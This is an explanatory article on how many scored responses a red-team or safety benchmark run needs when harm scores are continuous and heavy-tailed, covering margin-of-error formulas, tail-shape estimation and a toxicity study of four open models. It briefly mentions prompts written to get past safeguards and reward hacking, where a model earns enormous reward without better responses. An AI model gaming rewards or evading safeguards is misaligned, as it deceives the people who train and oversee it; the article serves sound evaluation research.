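# How many samples a red-team or benchmark run needs when safety scores are continuous and heavy-tailed

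## What does it mean to size an evaluation run?

Sizing an evaluation run means deciding how many model responses to collect and score. With too few, a second run on the same model could give a quite different result. With too many, the evaluator pays to generate and judge responses that barely change the result. Pollsters and trial statisticians worked out good methods for choosing a sample size decades ago, mostly for yes/no outcomes or for measurements that spread fairly evenly around an average. Safety tests of language models often produce scores that fit neither description. An evaluator who grades responses on a continuous scale of harm may find that nearly all of them score about zero while a few score extremely high, and the standard methods can then give misleading sample sizes.

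### From prompt to score

Each data point takes three steps. First, the evaluator sends the model a prompt, which might be an ordinary question, a request for something dangerous, or an attack written to get past the model's safeguards, as in red-teaming. The model then writes a response. It normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and harmful instructions on the next. Finally, a scorer turns the response into a number, the safety score, where higher means more harmful. The scorer may be a person, a classifier (a model trained to recognise, for example, toxic language) or a judge (a language model that grades responses against written rules).

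A sample is one scored response, so the sample size *n* is the number of scored responses. Twenty prompts answered five times each give 100 samples. Some evaluators use "sample" to mean the prompt instead, according to the glossary of *Best Practice* (2026) by NAAIMES, an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI.

Many safety scores have a fixed maximum. Detoxify, a widely used toxicity classifier, gives each text a number between 0 and 1. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), researchers found quite different toxic texts squeezed together within 0.005 of that ceiling. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, has a more elaborate score:

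$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E+N}{8}$$

Here *H* is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it does not. *E* and *N* are ratings from 1 to 4 of how executable the answer is and how much new risk it adds. An answer rated 3 and 2 on a severity-4 request scores 4 × 5/8 = 2.5. Every refusal scores 0, and the maximum score is 5.

Other scores have no such limit. Anthropic's SCONE-bench tests whether AI agents can break into smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and its score is the dollar value of the simulated theft. The maximum depends on how much money the targeted contracts hold, and a real attack on one such application, Balancer, took over $120 million in November 2025. *SEDATE* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour across languages, scored responses with a cost model, which outputs a raw number that rises with harm,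 and adjusted that number for response length. Log-likelihoods, which measure how probable a model finds a given text, can fall without limit but never exceed zero. The log-likelihood of a harmful text is therefore capped at the harmful end, but a score for how *improbable* the model finds a refusal has no cap there.

A maximum score limits how much one response can change the mean. On a 0-to-1 scale, a single response among 1,000 can shift the mean by at most 0.001, but when scores are in dollars, a single theft can be larger than the other 999 scores combined.

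### Stating the target and the error

An evaluator has to decide what quantity a run is meant to estimate before working out how many samples it needs. That quantity is called the estimand. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) borrowed the idea from clinical trials and split it into four choices: the population the claim covers, how the evaluator gathers and handles the data, the measurement, and the summary (a mean, for example). The estimator is the procedure that produces a number from the data, and the estimate is that number.

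The choice of population alone can change how many samples a run needs. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work by the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for the wider universe are larger because the benchmark could have included other questions. The choice of summary statistic also affects the sample size. NAAIMES recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. One worst-case statistic is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst scores above a chosen quantile, which generally takes far more samples to estimate than the mean.

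An estimate needs an error range. If a run gives a mean score of 0.08 and an interval from 0.06 to 0.10, the margin of error is the interval's half-width, 0.02. Coverage is the share of repeated runs in which the interval contains the true value, and a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that is supposed to reach 95% coverage. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) gives the same definition in terms of repeated studies. The 95% describes the procedure and holds only when the procedure's assumptions do. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows that drawing 100 maths problems from only ten templates, and computing intervals as if the problems were unrelated, gave "95%" intervals that contained the true score about half the time.

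A credible interval, by contrast, is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data, a statistical model of the scores and a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what the evaluator believed before the run. Most readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. A credible interval depends on the prior and the model as well as the data, so a poor choice of either can make the interval misleading.

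### Precision or power

A sample-size calculation can serve two different goals. One is power, which means having a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) contains a typical example. The study looked for judges that change their verdicts more often than the 5% rate seen in ordinary reruns. An 80% chance of detecting an excess of five percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level, required about 185 items. Detecting an excess of three points with the same power required 477.

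An evaluator who sizes for precision chooses a tolerable half-width, or some other measure of spread, and looks for the smallest *n* that achieves it. This requires no second system and no hypothesis to reject. Qiu plans this way, controlling the standard deviation of the final benchmark score.

Most sample-size advice for AI evaluators is about statistical power. Miller (2024) argues that evaluations are experiments and should be analyzed as such, and he includes power analysis among his planning tools. NAAIMES recommends power analysis for choosing the number of test items, though its guidance does not cover red-teaming. This is sound advice for comparing two models, but many safety questions are about one model, such as how much harm it does on average and whether that exceeds what its developer will tolerate. A statistically significant result does not answer these questions because,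 as the healthcare primer points out, even a tiny difference can be significant in a large sample. The number of samples a harm score needs therefore depends on how precisely the average harm must be estimated.

### An invented score to calculate with

The shape of the scores decides how hard precision is to get, and two numbers summarise most of it. For a score $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation (SD) $\sigma$,

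$$\text{skewness} = \frac{E[(X-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{E[(X-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

Skewness measures asymmetry and is large when a few scores lie far above the rest. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from rare, extreme values. A normal (bell-shaped) distribution has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3, and an exponential distribution has skewness 2 and kurtosis 9.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. A score with a maximum can be extremely skewed, but it cannot be heavy-tailed in this sense, because the probability of exceeding the maximum is zero. It is hard to establish whether real safety scores have heavy tails.

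The worked calculations use an invented score whose true properties can be computed exactly. It equals zero in 95% of responses. In the other 5% it follows a lognormal distribution with median 1 and log-scale SD 1, so its logarithm is a standard normal variable. If $Y$ is such a lognormal variable, then $E[Y^k] = e^{k^2/2}$. The zeros add nothing to the sum of $k$th powers, so the average $k$th power over all responses is $0.05\,e^{k^2/2}$ for positive $k$.

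| Power *k* | Average of the *k*-th power, non-zero scores only | Average of the *k*-th power, all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $e^{0.5}$ = 1.649 | 0.0824 |
| 2 | $e^{2}$ = 7.389 | 0.3695 |
| 3 | $e^{4.5}$ = 90.02 | 4.501 |
| 4 | $e^{8}$ = 2,981 | 149.0 |

The first row gives the mean, **0.0824**. The variance is the average square minus the squared mean, 0.3695 − 0.0068 = 0.3627, and its square root is the SD, **0.602**. For the skewness, the third power taken around the mean is

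$$4.501 - 3(0.0824)(0.3695) + 2(0.0824)^3 = 4.411,$$

and dividing by $0.602^3 = 0.2184$ gives **20.2**. The same expansion for the fourth power gives 147.6, and dividing by $0.602^4 = 0.1315$ gives a kurtosis of about **1,122**.

In this example, the SD is more than seven times the mean, and the worst 1% of responses contribute 56% of the mean. Only one response in 2,000 scores above about 10, yet those responses account for over a third of the variance. The lognormal is also fairly mild for a heavy-tailed distribution, since all its moments are finite and those of some others are not.

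The pile of zeros somewhat resembles real data. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the text GPT-2 wrote from non-toxic prompts scored near zero for toxicity, with 4.2% scoring above 0.5. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and toxicity scores stop at 1, so this result supports the pile near zero but not the long lognormal tail.

### Why most advice is for pass/fail scores

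Most safety benchmarks don't face this problem because they mainly report how many responses passed or failed. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) use pass/fail proportions as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels by prior research, industry standards or usage policies. The team searched machine-learning, language-processing and fairness venues by keyword, coded the benchmarks by hand with a second author checking each assignment, and stopped once new batches showed no new patterns. They call the counts indicative, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but the majority is large enough that a good deal of miscoding wouldn't reverse it.

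Even evaluators who start with a graded score often convert it to a binary label. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) counts a response as harmful if a judge scores it 0.75 or more. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) converts its guard model's score, which runs from 0 to 100, to safe or unsafe because most of the benchmarks used to test the model have only those two labels. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also uses binary labels. It acknowledges that the conversion discards severity, but defends it because several of its benchmarks were already pass/fail and the simpler statistical model is easier to fit.

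Advice on sample size has depended on the kind of data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) starts from the chance that a model which fails with probability *p* shows no failure in *n* attempts, $(1-p)^n$. If the model fails 1% of the time, it takes 299 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three responses per prompt, because the majority verdict from three matched the majority verdict from twenty about 95% of the time.

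For pass/fail scores, the failure rate determines the variance. If a fraction *p* of responses fail, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.25, so an evaluator can bound the required *n* before seeing any responses. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) applies this formula to a "metric score" in general and arrives at 246 samples for an expected score of 80% with a margin of five points. For a continuous score between 0 and 1 with mean *m*, $m(1-m)$ is the largest possible variance, so the formula is safe but can call for more samples than necessary. For an unbounded score the formula is meaningless, since a mean loss of $5 would give a negative sample size.

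A continuous score also measures severity. Suppose a second model also scores above zero in 5% of responses, but its non-zero scores have a median of 3, compared with 1 in the example. If every non-zero score counts as a failure, both models fail 5% of the time, but their mean scores are 0.082 and 0.247. Real models can differ in a similar way, at least in their errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe language models' mistakes are, reports 85 pairs of models with matching accuracy but different severity distributions, meaning that the 95% intervals for the fitted slope did not overlap. The value of this extra information depends on how well the scale measures harm, however. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm.

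The evaluator no longer knows the variance in advance and must estimate it from heavy-tailed scores. The standard error of that estimate, as a fraction of the true variance, is roughly $\sqrt{(\text{kurtosis}-1)/n}$. With 1,000 samples, that is about 4% for normally distributed scores and about 106% for the example score. With 500 samples, most estimates for the example score are also too low, because about 78% of runs contain none of the one-in-2,000 responses that account for a third of the variance. An evaluator who plugs a run's SD into a sample-size formula will therefore usually ask for too few samples.

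As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no published sizing procedure made specifically for heavy-tailed safety scores. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on software-engineering tasks, is among the nearest matches. It sets a minimum number of runs, a target interval width and a token budget, and keeps sampling with the aim of reaching that width. The idea carries over to harm scores, but a run that stops when its interval looks narrow may have the problem just described, where the interval is narrow only because the run has not yet sampled the rare extreme scores.

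## Are safety scores really heavy-tailed, and how much data does it take to tell?

The example score's distribution was chosen to have a long upper tail. Whether real safety scores have one must be determined from data, which is hard because only the few largest scores in a run provide evidence about the tail. Engineers who plan for floods and insurers who price rare disasters have the same problem, and evaluators of language models have begun to use their methods.

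### Reading the shape of a tail

The standard method, peaks over threshold, ignores most of the data. The analyst picks a high threshold $u$, such as the 95th percentile, keeps only the scores above it and subtracts $u$ from each. The differences are the excesses. A theorem from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, makes them useful. For nearly all continuous distributions met in practice, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

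$$\Pr(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale and $\xi$ is the tail shape. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-y/\sigma}$. Analysts usually estimate both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable.

A positive $\xi$ means a power-law tail, zero means exponential decay, and a negative value means the scores have an upper limit, as *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) explains. The distribution of the largest score in a big sample falls into the same three classes. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use these classes to study what happens when a developer generates many responses and keeps the top-scoring one. Their examples are the Pareto distribution for the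 power-law class, the normal for the exponential class and the beta for the class with an upper limit.

The value of $\xi$ also decides which averages exist. Far out in a power-law tail, the probability of exceeding $x$ falls like $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 1/\xi$. For a non-negative score,

$$E[X^k] = \int_0^\infty k\,x^{k-1}\Pr(X > x)\,dx,$$

and with that tail the integral is finite only if $k < 1/\xi$. The mean needs $k=1$, the variance $k=2$ and the kurtosis $k=4$.

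| Tail shape ξ | What is finite | Consequence for sizing a run |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | mean, variance and kurtosis | the error of an estimated variance has a formula |
| from 1/4 to just under 1/2 | mean and variance | the usual formula for the mean holds eventually, but the estimated SD settles slowly |
| from 1/2 to just under 1 | mean only | the error of the mean shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
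| 1 or more | none of these | the average never settles, whatever the sample size |

When $\xi$ lies between 1/2 and 1, the score has infinite variance and the typical error of the mean shrinks like $n^{-(1-\xi)}$. At $\xi = 0.75$, halving the error takes 16 times as many samples, compared with four times for a score with finite variance.

A $\xi$ of zero doesn't rule out heavy tails, because it covers everything from the normal distribution to the heavy-tailed lognormal. It also covers tails that fall like $e^{-x^\theta}$ with $\theta$ below 1, which are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the expected maximum of $n$ such scores can grow like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Both these distributions and the lognormal have finite variance, but a few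 large scores can still dominate a run of ordinary size.

The example score has a limiting $\xi$ of zero and all its moments are finite, but a fit to any realistic run would suggest a moderate power law. For a generalized Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding a value divided by the density at that value increases linearly with slope $\xi$. For the example score, this slope falls slowly, from about 0.32 at the threshold for the top 1% of responses to 0.25 at the top one in 2,000 and 0.18 at the top one in a million.

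Choosing the threshold is difficult because a low one lets ordinary scores distort the fit, while a high one leaves few excesses and makes the estimate noisy. The usual advice, repeated in *Extended Generalised Pareto Models*, is to take the lowest threshold above which the estimates are stable. *Estimating the Tail Index by using Model Averaging* (2014) describes 2,500 observations as relatively small for this kind of problem, and many safety runs have fewer.

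### Four models and 30,000 prompts

Luca Zhou applied this method to language models in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. Zhou tested whether two models with practically the same mean score and CVaR (here the average of the worst tenth of scores) could still differ in $\xi$. If so, tail shape would show a difference that the mean and CVaR miss.

Zhou tested four open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text fragments for testing whether models turn toxic. Detoxify then scored the continuations alone. Zhou fixed the rules before the 30,000-prompt runs. To compare two models, the data had to pass five checks:

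1. The 95% interval for the difference in mean score lies entirely within ±0.10.
2. The 95% interval for the difference in CVaR lies entirely within ±0.20.
3. Each model supplies at least 500 excesses.
4. The excesses pass an Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far data stray from a fitted distribution, with a p-value above 0.05.
5. The estimate of $\xi$ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points up or down.

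The tolerances in the first two checks apply to the logit of the score, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, which maps scores between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. Both checks require positive evidence that the models match, because a small enough run would show no significant difference between any two models. A pair that passed all five checks counted as different in tail shape only if the 95% intervals for $\xi$ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

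### How many excesses a comparison needs

The required sample size follows from a 1987 result by the statistician Richard Smith. If $\xi$ is above −1/2 and the number of excesses $n_{\text{exc}}$ is large, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\xi$ is approximately normal, with standard error $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n_{\text{exc}}}$. The variances of two independent estimates add, so with equal numbers of excesses and roughly equal shapes the standard error of their difference is

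$$(1+\xi)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{\text{exc}}}}.$$

A two-sided test at significance level $\alpha$ detects a true difference $\Delta\xi$ with power $1-\beta$ when $\Delta\xi$ is at least $z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta$ standard errors, where the $z$ values are cut-offs of the normal distribution. Squaring and solving for the number of excesses gives

$$n_{\text{exc}} \ge \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}.$$

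At the 5% level with 80% power, the cut-offs are 1.96 and 0.84, which sum to 2.80. With $\xi$ near zero, the numerator is 2 × 2.80² ≈ 15.7, and dividing by 0.10² gives about 1,570 excesses per model. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, one response in 20 produces an excess, so each model must generate about 31,400 responses. The table gives Zhou's figures, plus a last column that applies the same arithmetic to the 99th percentile.

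| Difference in ξ to detect | Excesses per model | Responses per model, 95th percentile | Responses per model, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 628,000 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 | 320,400 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 157,000 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 39,300 |

Heavier tails require more data. At $\xi = 0.3$, the factor $(1+\xi)^2$ is 1.69, which raises the number of excesses needed to detect a difference of 0.10 to about 2,650, or 53,000 responses with the threshold at the 95th percentile.

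Even these numbers are minimums for Zhou's purpose, because requiring non-overlapping intervals is stricter than the test behind the formula. Zhou checked this on artificial excesses with known shapes, using 80 simulated pairs for each combination of shape difference and sample size. When the true difference was 0.15, 79% of pairs passed with 1,000 excesses per model and 90% passed with 1,500, whereas the formula gives 80% power with 698. When the true difference was exactly 0.10, the pass rate levelled off at about 46%, because an estimate of a difference at the cut-off falls below it about half the time. When the shapes were identical, at most 4% of pairs passed.

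### Three results that fell apart

The study produced several apparent findings that a less careful analysis could have published. One came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou added random noise to Qwen's numerical representation of the prompt. The estimate of $\xi$ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount, a gap of 0.28, and the Anderson–Darling test did not reject either fit. But 2,000 prompts gave only 100 excesses per condition, and at these values the standard error of the difference is about 0.26, almost as large as the gap. The 95% intervals overlapped widely (0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33), which should have made any analyst suspicious, but a chart of the point estimates alone would have looked convincing. With 30,000 prompts the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of 0.009.

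Those values near 0.9 were wrong. On the raw 0-to-1 scale, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the four models' estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. Mistral-Nemo's 1.21 would mean an infinite average toxicity, which is impossible for a score capped at 1. Three of the four fits also failed the Anderson–Darling test.

Detoxify computes its score by mapping an unbounded number, the logit, into the range from 0 to 1. Most continuations score close to zero (the mean in the Qwen pilot was 0.003), where the logit is almost exactly $\ln s$ for a score $s$. If the logits have an exponential tail with scale $\sigma$, the probability of exceeding a small score $s$ falls like $s^{-1/\sigma}$, a power law with shape $\sigma$. The power law holds until scores pile up near 1. Zhou saw this pile-up at the 99th percentile, where about 14% of Mistral-Nemo's excesses came from scores above 0.9 and the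 estimate of $\xi$ was −1.01. With the same model, prompts and scorer, the estimated tail had an apparently infinite mean at one threshold and a hard upper limit at another.

Converting every score back to its logit removed the problem. At the 99th percentile the estimates of $\xi$ became −0.004 for Qwen, −0.055 for Llama-3.2-3B, −0.099 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.179 for Mistral-Nemo, and all four fits passed the test, so toxicity has a light tail on the logit scale. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which studies search systems whose similarity scores cannot exceed 1, instead keeps the original scale and forbids positive values of $\xi$ in the fit.

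The logit transform fixes the tail fit but doesn't help an evaluator who wants the average toxicity. On the logit scale, a change from 0.999 to 0.9999 is as large as a change from 0.5 to 0.91, and few people would call those equal increases in harm. The sample size for estimating the average should be based on the spread of the original scores.

The last apparent finding depended on the threshold. After the logit correction, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks only at the 97th percentile, where their estimates differed by 0.139 with non-overlapping intervals. Across a wider scan of thresholds, Qwen's estimate varied with an SD of 0.168, so a gap of that size could come from the choice of threshold, and the result failed the fifth check.

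The choice of cut-off also changed the result in *ERRORQUAKE*, which scored the errors of 21 models from 0 to 4 and measured how steeply the number of errors falls as severity rises. When the cut-off was chosen automatically, the rank correlation between model size and steepness was −0.56, which links larger models to heavier tails. With the cut-off fixed at 1.5, the correlation was +0.84, which links them to lighter tails. *ERRORQUAKE* treats both correlations as real, arguing that larger models make fewer small errors but a greater share of their errors are severe. That may be true, but when a conclusion reverses with the cut-off, preferring one cut-off requires a reason that does not depend on the result.

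### How strong the negative result is

No pair of models passed all of Zhou's checks. Five of the six pairs differed too much in mean or CVaR to count as matched, which left only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. Their estimates at the 99th percentile differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Halving the matching tolerances left no eligible pairs, and doubling them gave three, none of which passed.

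This evidence is weaker than one might expect from 30,000 responses per model. Zhou chose the 99th percentile after seeing the data, because it was the only threshold at which all four fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. It leaves about 300 excesses per model, fewer than the 500 that the third check requires. By the formula above, 300 excesses give 80% power only for differences of about 0.23 or more. The fifth check also cannot work properly, because no threshold exists two points above the 99th percentile. Zhou acknowledges choosing the threshold after the fact, and also that the study covers one dataset, that its verdict rests on a single matched pair and that its power at a difference of 0.10 is about 46%. Zhou concludes that the study detected no difference above the cut-off, which does not rule one out. The diagnosis of the bounded scale is better supported, because it explains why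 the raw estimates were impossible.

Zhou also scored the saved responses by how improbable the text was under another copy of Qwen, a score with no upper limit. The generalized Pareto distribution fitted badly for every model at every threshold, and the shape estimates at the 95th percentile ranged from −0.35 to +0.13. The highest scores went to fragments of code, website boilerplate and stray formatting, so the tail was a mixture of unusual texts with no common pattern. The score measured oddness more than harm, and there is no sign of a heavy power-law tail in the results.

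### Scores without a ceiling

The best earlier measurements concern reward models, which learn from human preferences to score responses, usually on an unbounded scale. Developers use these scores to train language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) investigated whether the errors in the scores could be heavy-tailed, because its proofs show that a language model could then get an enormous reward without giving better responses.

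Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the largest values divided by a cut-off and levels off at $\xi$ if the tail is a power law. Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier and Hill estimates that fluctuated around 0.20. An automated search for high-scoring strings reached a reward of only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama text.

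These measurements favour light tails, but they are limited evidence about harm. Kwa and colleagues studied the upper tail, whereas harmful responses fall in the lower tail because reward models give higher scores to better responses. Their histogram of Starling's scores for Llama's text is skewed left, so the longer tail is on the harmful side. They also note that their search could not cover all possible texts.

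More recent results for the upper tail are similar. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, collected 5,000 reward scores for each of two partly written answers to a competition maths problem. The bulk of the scores was lopsided, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Both examples came from one small model. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found that estimated tails varied greatly across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. However, they first rescaled the rewards to between 0 and 1 and called a tail "heavy" when many responses scored near the maximum, so their estimates don't show whether the rewards follow a power law. The variation still matters when pooling responses to different prompts, because a few unusual prompts may produce nearly all the extreme scores.

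Power laws look most plausible for damage measured in dollars. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) analysed thefts and failures in blockchain finance and found that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. It fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1.33. If that is the exponent $\alpha$ of the tail probability, $\xi$ is about 0.75 and the variance is infinite. If it is the exponent of the density, the tail is heavier and even the mean is infinite. The fit is doubtful, because the study reports a goodness-of-fit p-value below 0.001 as support, while a low value normally counts against the fitted distribution. The data also come from real incidents, not scored model responses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that losses caused by AI agents could become heavy-tailed as agents take on more consequential work, but this is a forecast, not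 a measurement.

### What an evaluator may assume

A score with a fixed minimum and maximum always has a finite variance, no larger than a quarter of the squared range. On *ERRORQUAKE*'s scale, the variance can be at most 4. This holds whatever the estimate of $\xi$, and a positive estimate for such a score points to a problem with the fit.

A score with finite variance can still be hard to average. A score that equals 1 in one response out of 1,000 and 0 otherwise has a skewness of 31.6, compared with 20.2 for the example score, which has no maximum. With the first score, a run of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no harmful response, which makes the estimated SD zero. Severe skewness is therefore the problem to plan for with toxicity classifiers and graded judges.

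If a score has no maximum, the evaluator can first plot the logarithm of the share of scores above $x$ against $x$. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a lighter tail curves downward, and a heavier tail flattens out. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) recommends this plot for reward-model errors. The evaluator can then estimate $\xi$ at several thresholds and look for a range where the estimates are roughly constant.

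An evaluator sizing a run for the mean mainly needs to know whether $\xi$ is below 1/2, which takes less data than comparing two models. For one model, the same reasoning gives

$$n_{\text{exc}} \approx \left(\frac{2.80\,(1+\xi)}{0.5-\xi}\right)^2$$

for an 80% chance that the 95% interval lies below 1/2. If the true $\xi$ is 0, about 30 excesses are enough, or roughly 630 responses with the threshold at the 95th percentile, although the normal approximation is crude with so few. If it is 0.3, the answer is about 330 excesses, which means 6,600 responses at the 95th percentile or 33,000 at the 99th. The example score looks like the second case, and a run of 1,000 responses could not show that its variance is finite.

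Even if the scores pass the check, a rare kind of response may behave differently from everything in the sample. Gui and colleagues prove that when choosing the best of $N$ responses, a defect confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores is nearly undetectable until $N$ reaches about $1/\delta$. Similarly, if one response in 10,000 triggers a catastrophic action, an evaluation run of 1,000 will probably miss it, and the tail fitted to the other scores won't reveal it. Extrapolating to rarer failures, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does for unseen queries, relies on the unseen cases resembling the seen ones. For damage in dollars, the money at stake sets a maximum, but it is often too large to help in choosing $n$. An evaluator with a few hundred responses would be safer with an estimator that tolerates infinite variance.

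## What does the usual margin-of-error formula give, and when does it fail?

The standard formula for sample size assumes that a run's average score is approximately normally distributed, which is true of large enough runs when the scores have finite variance. If most scores are zero, the run may have to be very large before this assumption holds, and the formula also needs the variance of the scores, which nobody knows in advance.

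### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a run produces $n$ independent scores with mean $\mu$ and SD $\sigma$. If the evaluator repeated the run many times, the averages would vary from run to run with an SD of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, called the standard error. The central limit theorem adds that, as $n$ grows, the distribution of these averages approaches a normal curve whatever the shape of the individual scores, as long as their variance is finite. A normal variable lies within $z = 1.96$ SDs of its mean 95% of the time, so the interval

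$$\bar{X} \pm z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

around the run's average $\bar{X}$ contains $\mu$ in about 95% of runs. Its half-width is $z\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Setting this equal to the largest tolerable half-width $\varepsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{z^2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Often the evaluator has no natural margin in score units and would rather know the mean to within, say, 20% of its value. Writing $\varepsilon = r\mu$, where $r$ is the relative margin, turns the formula into

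$$n = \frac{z^2(\sigma/\mu)^2}{r^2}.$$

For a fixed confidence level and relative margin, the sample size depends only on the ratio of the SD to the mean. A score whose SD is half its mean needs about 24 samples for a margin of 20% of the mean. For the example score, $(\sigma/\mu)^2$ is 53.4, so the same margin needs 3.84 × 53.4 / 0.04 ≈ 5,126 samples.

| Relative margin | Half-width | Samples | Non-zero scores expected |
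|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.041 | 820 | 41 |
| 20% | 0.0165 | 5,126 | 256 |
| 10% | 0.0082 | 20,500 | 1,025 |
| 5% | 0.0041 | 82,000 | 4,100 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of samples needed. These figures assume that the evaluator knows $\sigma$ and that the normal approximation is accurate at the resulting $n$.

### Scores between 0 and 1

The proportion formula in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* uses $m(1-m)$ in place of $\sigma^2$, where $m$ is the expected score. It is safe for scores between 0 and 1 because squaring such a score never makes it larger, so $X^2 \le X$ and $E[X^2] \le m$. Therefore

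$$\text{Var}(X) = E[X^2] - m^2 \le m - m^2 = m(1-m),$$

with equality only when every score is exactly 0 or 1. The more the scores bunch together between those extremes, the more the formula overstates the sample size. If toxicity scores average 0.02 with an SD of 0.05, their variance is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.0196, so the formula gives nearly eight times as many samples as the evaluator needs.

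The bound depends on guessing $m$ correctly. Below 0.5 it rises with $m$, so an evaluator who plans for a mean of 0.01 when the true mean is 0.04 may collect only about a quarter of the samples the bound requires. Only a variance of 0.25 is safe for every $m$, and it gives 385 samples for a margin of 0.05.

The sample size depends on the margin as much as on the variance, and an absolute margin that suits an accuracy of 80% can be useless for a rare harm. In Zhou's pilot run with Qwen, the mean toxicity was 0.003. With the guide's margin of five percentage points, the formula gives only five samples, because the margin is about 17 times the mean and almost any run would meet it. A 20% relative margin takes up to 31,900 samples.

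For a score from 0 to some other maximum $B$, the same argument bounds the variance by $m(B-m)$. Grades from 0 to 5 with a mean of 0.5 have a variance of at most 2.25. A score without a maximum has no such bound, and the proportion formula can then give far too few samples. For the example score, $m(1-m)$ is 0.076, while the true variance is 0.363. With a half-width of 0.0165, the proportion formula gives 1,069 samples, but the run needs 5,126.

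### Planning for a typical width or an assured one

A run's reported interval uses $s$, the SD of the scores it collected, in place of $\sigma$, so the half-width varies from run to run. If the sample size is chosen to hit the target width on average, roughly half of all runs will have a wider interval than planned, even when the scores are normal.

Accuracy in parameter estimation, an approach that the methodologist Ken Kelley and colleagues developed, deals with this by adding an assurance. The evaluator states both a target half-width and the probability of meeting it, such as 90%, and looks for the smallest $n$ with

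$$\Pr\!\left(z\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 0.90.$$

For normal scores, $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, so the condition becomes

$$n \ge \frac{z^2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{0.90,\,n-1}}{n-1},$$

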